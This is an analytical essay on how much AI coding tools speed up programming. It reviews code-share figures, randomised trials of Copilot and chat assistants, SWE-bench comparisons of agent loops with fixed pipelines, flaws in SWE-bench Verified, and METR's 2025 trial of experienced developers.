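Google put AI's share of its code at 50% in June 2024 and at just over 25% four months later. Its engineers probably didn't halve their use of AI in between. A different denominator alone could explain the drop. Suppose that, of every 100 characters in a finished change, engineers type 25, accept 25 from the completion tool and paste 50 from elsewhere. The tool's share is 50% if the total excludes pasted code and 25% if it includes it. Pichai didn't define the measure behind the later figure, so this is only one possible explanation.

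Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75% may differ because of the tools, the programming languages, the amount of routine code, or how each company counts lines that AI wrote and an engineer then changed. Daniotti and colleagues' 29% is close to the shares claimed at Microsoft and Amazon. They find this reassuring, but it is weak support, since those companies may be counting something other than functions. GitHub, Google and Anthropic also sell coding assistants, and Pichai gave the 75% figure in an announcement for Google's cloud customers.

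### From characters to minutes

Even a well-defined code share is a poor guide to time saved. Suppose the online shop's programmer spends five hours on a feature that needs 6,000 characters of new code. At 100 characters a minute, she types for one hour. She spends the other four reading existing code, deciding what to write, running tests and answering reviewers.

With a completion tool, she accepts 60 suggestions of 40 characters each. The tool writes 2,400 characters, or 40% of the code, and saves her 24 minutes of typing. But at an acceptance rate of 30%, she has to look at 200 suggestions. If she needs three seconds to judge each one, she spends 10 minutes judging them. She therefore saves 14 minutes out of 300, slightly less than 5%. If the tool had written every character instantly and correctly, she would have saved only the hour of typing, or 20% of the total time.

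Counting keystrokes saved, as Meta did for a later version of CodeCompose in *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), would not help much, because it also measures only typing. Acceptance rates may better reflect how useful programmers find an assistant, though programmers who feel more productive do not necessarily finish sooner. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) found that how productive Copilot users felt was more closely related to how often they accepted suggestions than to whether the accepted code stayed in the project.

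The share of code an assistant writes can also understate how much it helps. One Meta engineer worked with a library whose commands can take hundreds of settings, and used to spend several minutes looking up the right one. CodeCompose supplied it several times a day, in suggestions only a few characters long. If one such suggestion spared the shop's programmer a 15-minute search, her total saving would double while the tool's share of her code stayed at 40%. But another Meta engineer thought CodeCompose slowed their work because it suggested functions that did not exist.

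With an agent, the share is an even worse measure of time saved, because the agent may also find the right files and run the tests. Suppose it writes all 6,000 characters of the shop's new feature. The programmer saves four hours if she needs ten minutes to describe the task and fifty to review the result, but she loses an hour if the agent misunderstands the task and she spends six hours correcting it. The agent's share of the code is 100% in both cases, as long as it does all the typing.

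## Randomised trials of code completion and chat

Researchers can measure how much time an assistant saves by randomly choosing which programmers get it. The groups with and without it then contain a similar mix of fast and slow, keen and reluctant programmers, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the tool. Companies and universities ran several such trials between 2022 and 2024, mostly with assistants that could suggest code but not run it. The results show how useful AI was to programmers who still carried out every step themselves.

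### A web server in 71 minutes

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, reported one of the largest gains. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot, which then ran on Codex. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that would read a request for a file and return either the file or the right error code. They could search the web and see the 12 tests their code had to pass. The researchers timed each programmer until they submitted a version that passed all 12.

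Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. Peng and colleagues call this 55.8% faster, which here means 55.8% less time, so a programmer with Copilot could complete more than twice as many such tasks in a day. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 21% to 89% less time. It is wide because only 35 people in each group completed the task and the final survey, and their times varied greatly. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the result held up when the researchers excluded them.

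The task was nearly ideal for Copilot. Simple web servers are a common exercise, so Codex's training data probably included many of them. The programmers started with a nearly empty project, clear instructions and ready-made tests, and they didn't have to understand a colleague's code or satisfy a reviewer. Fixing the online shop's delivery bug was the opposite kind of task, because most of the work was finding the two places to correct.

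Pay in the experiment also depended on speed, from 160 dollars for finishing within half an hour to 20 dollars for taking more than two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues, three of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, caution that the gain may differ for other tasks and note that they did not examine code quality.

Not every small experiment found a gain. *Lost at C* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which developers did one task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, an older completion feature that doesn't use AI. The difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was small or some participants ran out of time.

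### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work instead of a set task. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer had each offered Copilot to a random selection of developers before the others, to help decide whether to adopt it. Across the three trials, which included 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

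Microsoft's trial began in September 2022 with an email inviting about half of the trial's 1,746 developers to sign up for Copilot. It ended in spring 2023, earlier than planned, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too. Accenture's trial began in July 2023 in its Southeast Asian offices. The company trained the developers who were offered Copilot, asked managers to encourage its use, and opened it to the control group in December. The manufacturer invited all its developers over about six weeks in autumn 2023 and randomised only the order of the invitations, which left little time to compare developers who had been invited with those who had not.

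| Company | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.38% | 12.88 | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.94% | 18.72 | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.03% | 42.63 | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| All three | 4,867 | +26.08% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% | 100% |

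Only Microsoft's estimate is statistically significant by itself. Cui and colleagues weighted each estimate by its precision, so the manufacturer's estimate received only 6% of the weight in the average, even though the manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers. The total of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Even large samples gave imprecise results because pull requests are rare and unevenly spread. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.87 each per week and completed none in 63% of weeks. At Accenture, where changes go into clients' live systems and need more checks, the average was 0.13, or about one every eight weeks.

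### How the researchers handled low take-up

Many developers who could have used Copilot didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. At Accenture, even with training and encouragement, take-up levelled off at around 60%.

Comparing everyone invited to use a tool with everyone who wasn't understates the tool's effect if most of the invited group ignores it. Cui and colleagues report this comparison for Microsoft and Accenture in an online appendix, using the period before the control groups gained access. Offering Copilot raised pull requests by 3.91% at Microsoft and 9.41% at Accenture. The combined figure is 4.66%, with a standard error of 3.56, so it could easily be due to chance.

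The researchers estimated the effect of using Copilot by treating the random offer as an instrument, essentially dividing the effect of the offer by the additional take-up it produced. Suppose the offer raises a group's average output by 4%, and a fifth of the group starts using Copilot because of it. If the offer changed nothing for the rest, those who started must have raised their output by an average of 20%. Dividing by a fifth also multiplies the chance error by five, which makes the confidence intervals wide. The result applies to developers who start using a tool when offered it, and they may be the ones with the most to gain.

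Cui and colleagues also gave more weight to weeks in which take-up differed most between the two groups, such as those in March 2023 at Microsoft. This makes the estimate more precise, but it also changes the estimate if Copilot's effect varied over time. Without the weighting, the combined gain is 18.73% with a standard error of 15.1 and is no longer statistically significant.

Accenture began another trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who stayed, Copilot users completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, though the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate and the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including this trial lowers the overall gain to 21.34%. When *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* appeared in *Management Science*, its abstract included a new statement that results "vary across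 experiments".

The results for other measures of output are mixed. Commits rose by 13.55%, which could be chance, and builds, which turn code into a program that can run, rose by 38.38%. More builds may mean more work, or more trial and error with Copilot's suggestions. At Accenture, builds nearly doubled while the share that succeeded fell by 17%, which fits more trial and error, but at Microsoft the success rate barely changed.

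Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without relying on randomisation, by comparing developers' output before and after they adopted Copilot. By that method, pull requests rose by only 6.24%. This figure is far more precise than the trials' estimate, but it shares a weakness with Daniotti and colleagues' 3.6% increase in commits, because developers chose when to start. It falls just inside the trials' confidence interval, so the two methods conflict less than the headline figures suggest.

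### An everyday task at Google

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, returned to a single timed task but made it resemble daily work at Google. In summer 2024, they randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to work with or without AI. Each engineer received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to turn it into a service that records messages from a fictional product. They had to search and edit unfamiliar code, update the tests and get everything to pass.

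Engineers in the AI group had three AI features. One completed code, another adjusted pasted code to fit the code around it, and the third let the engineer describe a change in words and then accept or reject the result. None of them ran the code or decided what to do next.

Engineers with AI finished in 96 minutes on average and those without it in 114, a statistically significant difference. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI, the researchers' best estimate is that AI reduced the time by 21%. The 95% interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the trial suggests a moderate gain but doesn't quite rule out no gain. By Google's own measure, its completion tool was supplying half of the company's code at the time, yet the engineers in the trial saved only about a fifth of their time, even though they also had two other features.

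The trials disagree about who benefits most. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers. Cui and colleagues could examine this only at Microsoft. The gain in pull requests there was 39% for newer employees and 13% for longer-serving ones, and 40% for junior positions and 7% for senior ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Newer employees were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month. The researchers counted anyone who had tried Copilot as a user, so the smaller gain for longer-serving developers may partly reflect people who had stopped using it.

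At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The results may differ partly because "experience" can mean different things. A developer new to Microsoft may have programmed for 20 years and need help mainly with an unfamiliar project, while a real beginner may be unable to tell whether a suggestion is wrong.

### Three weeks without a measurable effect

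*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) found no statistically significant change in any of its six measures of work. The researchers surveyed 228 engineers at a large software company and randomly assigned those who were new to Copilot to use it for three weeks or go without. After dropouts and exclusions, 106 people remained, but 42 were already using Copilot, which left 35 new users to compare with 29 engineers in the control group. The new users completed 0.1 more pull requests than the control group, changed less code and spent less time in their programming tools, but all these differences could be due to chance.

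A trial of this size could easily miss a real gain. If output varied as much as it did among the Microsoft developers in Cui and colleagues' study, a 26% gain would be about 0.23 pull requests a week, roughly the standard error to expect when comparing 35 people with 29 over three weeks. About a quarter of the treatment group never used AI tools, and a quarter of the control group did. Butler and colleagues excluded these people from the final sample, which made it smaller and left the groups less evenly matched. Many of the new users had little time to code because they were planning, on call or on holiday.

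The engineers who were new to AI coding tools did come to rate them more highly. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, and their liking for them rose from 2.72 to 3.61, although their trust in them stayed the same. They may have noticed a benefit that the trial was too small to detect, or they may have enjoyed the work more. Peng and colleagues' freelancers underestimated Copilot's benefit. They thought it had raised their productivity by 35%, when it had cut their time by more than half.

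### Few trials of chat

In their diaries, engineers in Butler and colleagues' trial often described asking Copilot questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. One engineer thought its chat feature had made them 50% more productive. But the trial compared people with and without the whole product, so it can't separate the effect of chat from that of completion.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested code completion and chat separately. They recruited 243 people, four fifths of them computer science students, to solve short Python tasks on a special website for 35 minutes. They randomly assigned each person to work with no AI, code completion or a chat window, using models of different abilities. Participants without AI needed 400 seconds per task on average. Those with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in either form, needed 78 seconds less, or about 20%.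 Those with a larger version of Meta's Code Llama needed 64 seconds less and those with a smaller version needed 10 seconds more, but neither difference was statistically significant. No form of AI significantly increased the number of tasks completed.

With comparable models, participants did about equally well with chat and completion, but they rated chat as significantly more helpful. The comparison put chat at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the chat model had no access to the task or the code in the editor, so participants had to explain both. On the other hand, participants could not search the web, so the group without AI had less help than programmers normally do.

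Better models made less difference than their test scores suggested. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama on a standard programming benchmark, but people using it were only 8.3% faster, with an interval that includes zero. The researchers later added a non-randomised group using GPT-4o, a newer model, and found no significant improvement over GPT-3.5. On tasks that take about six minutes, people probably spend much of their time reading instructions, writing questions and moving code, and a better model does not shorten these steps. Gwern's economic claim predicts this pattern, although longer and harder tasks might leave more room for a better model to help.

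There is little other evidence on chat. Mozannar and colleagues list five earlier studies, with between 14 and 69 participants each. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups of students took turns using ChatGPT. Both times, the group with access finished its practical exercises in less than half the time and scored higher. But a chatbot can often do beginners' exercises by itself, so the result is weak evidence about professional work. *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023) compares ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. ChatGPT users spent longer revising their code after it first ran.

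None of these studies randomly assigned professional developers access to chat and followed their ordinary work for months, as Cui and colleagues' trials did for code completion. Chat's effect on professional programming is therefore poorly measured, even though chat was the most capable form of advice before agents arrived.

### The range of gains

The published figures need converting to time saved before they can be compared. If working hours stay the same, 26% more pull requests means 21% less time for each one. The estimates from Cui and colleagues, from Google and from the GPT-3.5 users in Mozannar and colleagues' study therefore all amount to a time saving of about a fifth. Peng and colleagues' 56% looks like the result of an unusually suitable task, and Butler and colleagues' trial is too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain. For professionals on realistic work, the confidence intervals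 range from almost no saving to about 40%.

The two studies agree on a fifth partly by coincidence, because Paradis and colleagues timed a coding task while Cui and colleagues counted the output of whole working weeks. One study that Butler and colleagues cite found that developers spend 21% of their time coding. If the rest of the work on a pull request took as long as before, eliminating coding time would raise output by only 27%. To reach 26% with a tool that saves a fifth of coding time, developers would have to spend nearly all the saved time on more coding. Cui and colleagues doubt that developers do this, so the effect on the whole job seems more likely to be in the lower half of the interval Cui and colleagues report, unless Copilot also saves much of the time spent searching and reading.

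Some of the saving could also be lost later, if code written with AI is harder to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers with AI assistants finished a first task in a median of 30.7% less time. Other developers then extended the code without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes when the original author had used AI and 173 minutes when the author had not, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. A second analysis weakly suggested that AI-assisted code was slower to extend, but this result was also very uncertain.

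These gains apply to models from 2022 to mid-2024: Codex, the later models behind Copilot in 2023, GPT-3.5, and the models Google used internally in summer 2024. None of the four trials with professional programmers (by Peng, Cui, Butler, Paradis and their colleagues) tested a 2025 or 2026 model as an adviser whose suggestions people carried out by hand.

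## Benchmark tests of the same model with and without an agent loop

The trials measured what people could do with an assistant. Benchmarks test the model without a user, so they can't measure time saved, but researchers can keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. If a model solves more tasks when it chooses its own steps than when it follows a fixed sequence, that supports Gwern's claim that acting makes an AI more capable.

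### Many answers and no actions

A model can solve many more problems when it gets more attempts, even if it chooses no actions. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote 164 short Python problems, each with a description of a function and some tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one answer per problem. With 100 answers per problem, it solved 70.2%, counting a problem as solved if any answer passed the tests.

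If each answer is right with probability p, at least one of k independent answers is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Codex solved one problem, which asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of text, in about 1 of 200 attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts would raise its chance of getting at least one right answer from 0.5% to 39%. Since p is unknown, Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem and counted the correct ones, c. They calculated how often k answers picked at random from the 200 would include a correct one, which is 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

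Results for Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, show how much of this gain depended on running the code. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer each. Generating 100 answers per problem and choosing the one with the highest average probability under the model, without running any, raised this to 44.5%. Choosing an answer that passed the tests instead raised it to 77.5%. Running the code therefore accounted for 33 of the 40 percentage points gained.

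However, this method used the same tests to choose the answer and to score it. A programmer who asks for new code rarely has a complete set of tests, so 77.5% is the most this method could achieve with 100 answers. Still, running the tests took only a short script, and the model made no decisions about what to do.

### What a SWE-bench task asks

The Codex problems require no searching, because the description contains everything the model needs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark closer to everyday work, with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that resolved a real issue and changed the project's tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

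A grading program applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. At least one of them failed before the human fix and passed after it. Others, typically about 50, check that existing features still work. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. In the online shop, a patch that corrected the delivery rule in the checkout but not in the invoices would score nothing.

The projects average 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, while the human fixes change an average of 33 lines. Jimenez and colleagues' baseline used a keyword search to find files that resembled the issue, pasted them into the prompt and asked for a patch in a single response. Claude 2, the best model they initially tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In nearly half of the tasks, a typical search found none of the files that the human fix had changed. Claude 2 solved 4.8% when the researchers supplied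 the right files, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the lines around the changes.

The baseline also failed because many of its patches didn't match the code they were meant to change. On SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 simpler tasks, the grading program could apply only 30% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches. Almost any system that helped the model find the right file and edit it correctly would have done better.

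### A free loop and a fixed sequence

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models in a loop where the model chooses each action. At each step, the model writes a short thought and a command, and the harness returns the result. The commands let it search the project, view 100 lines at a time, edit a range of lines and run programs. If an edit would break the file's syntax, the harness rejects it and reports the error. GPT-4 Turbo typically began by reproducing the bug or searching for its cause, then alternated between editing and running the code.

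In this loop, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the Lite tasks, compared with 2.7% in a single pass. A loop with only the ordinary command line solved 11.0%, so part of the gain came from the specially designed commands. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, the model solved 12.0%, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no search commands at all. It tended to look through every result the tool returned until it used up its budget or context window.

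Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the loop was necessary at all. Their system takes the model through the same steps on every task:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and names the most suspicious ones. A similarity search adds more.
2. It reads outlines of those files, then the relevant code, and narrows the search to a few places.
3. It writes 40 candidate patches for those places, as well as tests meant to reproduce the fault.
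4. A program runs the project's existing tests and the best new test on the candidates. From those that do best, it submits the patch that occurs most often.

In Agentless, the model answers a question at each step but never chooses the next step. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction, describing a pipeline as work whose order people fix in advance. Agentless is thus fairly close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, since it scores a set of options and presents the best one.

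With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of the Lite tasks at an average cost of $0.70, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. Agentless kept its lead on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 after engineers screened out unfair ones.

| Model and task set | Single pass | SWE-agent (free loop) | Agentless (fixed sequence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Lite | 4.3%, $0.25 | 13.0%, $2.18 | – |
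| GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | 2.7%, $0.13 | 18.0%, $1.67 | – |
| GPT-4o, Lite | – | 18.3%, $2.53 | 32.0%, $0.70 |
| GPT-4o, Verified | – | 23.2% | 38.8% |

The costs are not quite comparable because the first two rows average SWE-agent's cost over solved tasks only, and failed runs were longer and more expensive. Xia and colleagues give $2.51 for SWE-agent with GPT-4, presumably because they include failed runs. By that figure, Agentless cost a little over a quarter as much as SWE-agent.

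MentatBot, a commercial agent that also used GPT-4o, beat Agentless by solving 38.0% of the Lite tasks, although its makers had not released its code. Still, Agentless did well enough that OpenAI used it when reporting GPT-4o's and o1's scores on SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, then, having people choose the steps for GPT-4o worked at least as well as letting the model choose them in most of the available agent loops.

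### How newer models compare

By September 2025, agents led the Verified leaderboard. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) attributes this to their handling of complex issues, especially those involving several files, where a fixed sequence of steps is too rigid. In the shop's delivery bug, for example, if the locating step finds the checkout code but misses the invoice code, all 40 patches fail the invoice test. Agentless cannot go back and search again, so it submits one of them anyway. An agent can read the failure message and look for the second mistake.

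Leaderboards mix different models, however, and comparisons of the same model gave less support to agents at first. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of the Verified tasks in a free agent loop, according to Xia and colleagues. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same version at 50.8% in a pipeline like Agentless. It also lists DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 57.6% in such a pipeline. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) reports only 30.3% for R1-0528 on 100 Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a loop that offers just the command line. The 27-point difference is weak evidence about the value of the loop itself, because the pipeline chose from 40 patches and the two tests used different sets of tasks.

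Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran a more systematic comparison on newer models in *Pairing Matters*. They gave 100 Verified tasks to three open models, each in six harnesses, and graded all 1,800 runs the same way. The numbers below are tasks solved.

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (free loop) | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode (free loop) | 61 | 51 | 44 |
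| mini-SWE-agent (free loop) | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent (free loop) | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover (free search, then repair) | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Agentless (fixed sequence, reduced) | 39 | 23 | 17 |

The best free loop beat Agentless by 24 tasks with Qwen, 28 with GLM and 37 with Devstral. This reverses the 2024 result with GPT-4o, in which Agentless beat SWE-agent by 16 percentage points on the full Verified set.

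Zhao and colleagues' comparison favored the agent loops. They ran a reduced Agentless, which wrote a single patch and did not test it, while the loops could run code and used far more computation. Qwen typically made 119 calls per task in OpenHands and 4 in Agentless. For each task solved, OpenHands processed 15.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and Agentless about 0.1 million. The difference in cost would be smaller than the difference in tokens, because repeated text is cheaper to process, but Agentless could have written and tested a great many patches with the tokens OpenHands used. Picking the best of four loops after seeing the results also favors the loops. On average, the four loops solved 12 more tasks than Agentless with Qwen, 25 more with GLM and 21 more with Devstral.

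Adding an agent loop sometimes made a model perform worse. Qwen solved only 22 tasks in SWE-agent, 17 fewer than in Agentless. In 95% of its SWE-agent failures, it stalled, repeated useless actions or used up its budget before finishing a repair. Gwern's proof does not apply to this kind of agent, because it hasn't learned when to stop acting.

These are small models that a company can run on its own hardware, and stronger models seem to benefit less from the harness. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of larger development tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 14 tasks in Claude Code and 14 in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler loop that cost 2.8 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

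### Models trained inside the loop

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained coding models inside agent loops, which makes comparisons with pipelines harder to interpret. Training for Qwen3-Coder-Next emphasised long agent tasks and recovery from failed commands. Mistral developed Devstral with the company behind OpenHands. Putting such a model into a pipeline removes both its freedom to choose steps and the conditions it was trained in.

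Devstral shows how large the second effect could be. It solved 54 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in mini-SWE-agent, although both are free loops. If switching between free loops can lower the score by 32 tasks, the loss of freedom may not explain much of the 37-task drop in Agentless. Some of the 32-task drop could also come from mini-SWE-agent's sparse commands, since a model can benefit from good tools even in a harness it wasn't trained in.

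*LoopsBench* (2026) offers some evidence on this with 112 harder tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 13.4% of them in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but only 5.4% in SWE-agent and 4.5% in mini-SWE-agent, so it seems to benefit from using its developer's harness. But GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, solved 14.3% in Codex and 13.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, a difference of one task. Familiarity with a particular harness therefore can't have mattered much for GPT-5.5, though both harnesses are free loops and the result does not show how it would do in a pipeline. The model also mattered, since GPT-4o solved only 1.8% in Codex.

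Kimi-Dev, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained in the opposite order. Its developers say that reinforcement learning is difficult in long loops. The reward usually comes only at the end, when the final patch passes its tests, so it is hard to determine which of dozens of steps helped, and training often becomes unstable. A single step of a pipeline is easier to reward, so they trained the model to write patches and tests separately and rewarded each patch that passed the project's real tests. The model learned from the results of running code without choosing to run any itself.

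Kimi-Dev solved 60.4% of the Verified tasks in the pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests per task, and 48.0% with one of each. The developers then trained it on 5,000 recorded agent runs, and it solved 48.6% in a free loop with one attempt per task, practically the same as the pipeline with one patch and one test. But this comparison favours the pipeline, because Kimi-Dev had far more training for that method, whereas Zhao and colleagues' comparison favours the loops.

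A fair test would start with two copies of one base model, train one for the loop and the other for the pipeline with equal effort, and let both use the same amount of computation on each task. Developers have already adapted a finished model to one of the two harnesses, so testing it in both shows only which harness suits that model.

### Defects in SWE-bench Verified

Most of these scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI has abandoned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

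In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details. In one task, a diagram tool must take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check that two other faults are fixed. Another 5.1% had other problems.

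The models' training data also contained some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of human fixes, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

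These defects distort comparisons of harnesses less than comparisons of models. Both the agent and the pipeline fail an impossible test, and Zhao and colleagues removed the tasks in which they noticed grading errors. Memorization is a bigger problem, because a model that has memorized which file the human fix changed has less need to search for it. The benchmark may therefore understate how much a free loop helps with a company's private code, which was not in the model's training data.

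OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. Within eight months, leading models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro too.

### Reading, running and deciding

Xia and colleagues tested Agentless with parts removed, which lets us estimate where the early gains came from. When Agentless located the code, wrote 40 patches and submitted the most common one without running anything, GPT-4o solved 77 of the 300 Lite tasks (25.7%). Running the project's existing tests to eliminate bad patches raised this to 81, and adding tests the model had written raised it to 96 (32.0%).

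No single-pass score is available for GPT-4o, but GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as GPT-4o in SWE-agent, so its single-pass score of 2.7% is a reasonable baseline. Of the 29 points gained over that baseline, about 23 came from finding the right code, writing patches in a usable format and making several attempts, and about 6 came from running tests. None came from letting the model decide what to do next. SWE-agent, which did let the model decide, scored 14 points lower.

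Better tests would have contributed more. For 213 tasks, the model wrote a test that appeared to reproduce the fault, but only 94 of these tests passed with the human fix applied. Perfect selection among the candidate patches would have solved 126 tasks.

A model that only read the code could solve more tasks than the early baseline suggested. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the entire project in its prompt and no tools. It solved 38% of the Verified tasks, compared with 32% for carefully tuned agent systems. But free search had an advantage when the issue gave no clue about where the fault was. On those tasks, the commercial agents in Xia and colleagues' comparison did better than Agentless.

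The estimate for the models of 2026 is rougher. The best loops solved 24 to 37 more tasks out of 100 than the reduced Agentless. Kimi-Dev gained 12 points when its pipeline produced 40 patches and 40 tests instead of one of each. If the models in Zhao and colleagues' study gained as much, the loops' lead would shrink to between 12 and 25 tasks. A pipeline could then have solved roughly four fifths as many tasks as the best loop with Qwen, about two thirds as many with GLM and just over half as many with Devstral. The models' freedom to choose their steps can account for at most the remaining difference, which also includes the effects of the loops' extra computation and their better fit with the models' training.

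Without an agent, a programmer could carry out the four exchanges in the reduced version of Agentless by hand with a chat assistant, or have a program write and test 40 patches and show her the best one. But she would be unlikely to relay the 119 exchanges that Qwen typically needed in OpenHands.

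## Randomised trials after agents arrived

From early 2025, researchers could run trials with programmers who had access to agents. In the best-known trial, AI made experienced developers slower.

### Sixteen developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR paid 16 experienced developers 150 dollars an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. On average, the developers had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

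Each developer listed real bugs and feature requests and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then simulated a coin toss for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tools or none. Otherwise, the developer could not use generative AI, including completion tools based on language models. The developers recorded their screens, submitted pull requests as usual and reported the time they had spent, including any corrections after review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited, and spent an average of two hours on each.

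This design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier trials. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between people matter little. The developers also defined their tasks before the coin toss, so AI could not inflate the result by leading them to split the same work into more pull requests.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the AI group had tasks that the developers had estimated would take slightly longer. The researchers corrected for this with the equation log T = α + β·A + δ·log F, where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's estimate of the time without AI. The effect of AI for a given F is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The researchers found a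 similar slowdown when they measured time from the screen recordings.

The interval mainly reflects chance differences between tasks. Another 16 developers, on other projects, might have had a different result.

### Which AI the developers used

The developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On tasks where they could use AI, they used Cursor's agent 55% of the time and its chat 48% of the time, sometimes using both. They also had autocomplete running on the vast majority of these tasks. In a sample of 44 recordings of these tasks, they never prompted a model in 16%.

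Most of the work in METR's trial took place in February and March 2025, just as supervised agents were reaching the main products. One participant, writing later on LessWrong (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*), could not remember whether they had used agents at the start. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agent use on GitHub, notes that the trial's agent had limited abilities and that developers worked with it interactively rather than leaving it to work alone.

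The trial therefore compared a mixture of completion, chat and early supervised agents with no AI, so it doesn't show that agents are worse than advisers. Comparing the tasks developers did with the agent to those they did with chat wouldn't show this either, because developers chose which tool to use and may have saved one for harder work.

### Twenty possible explanations

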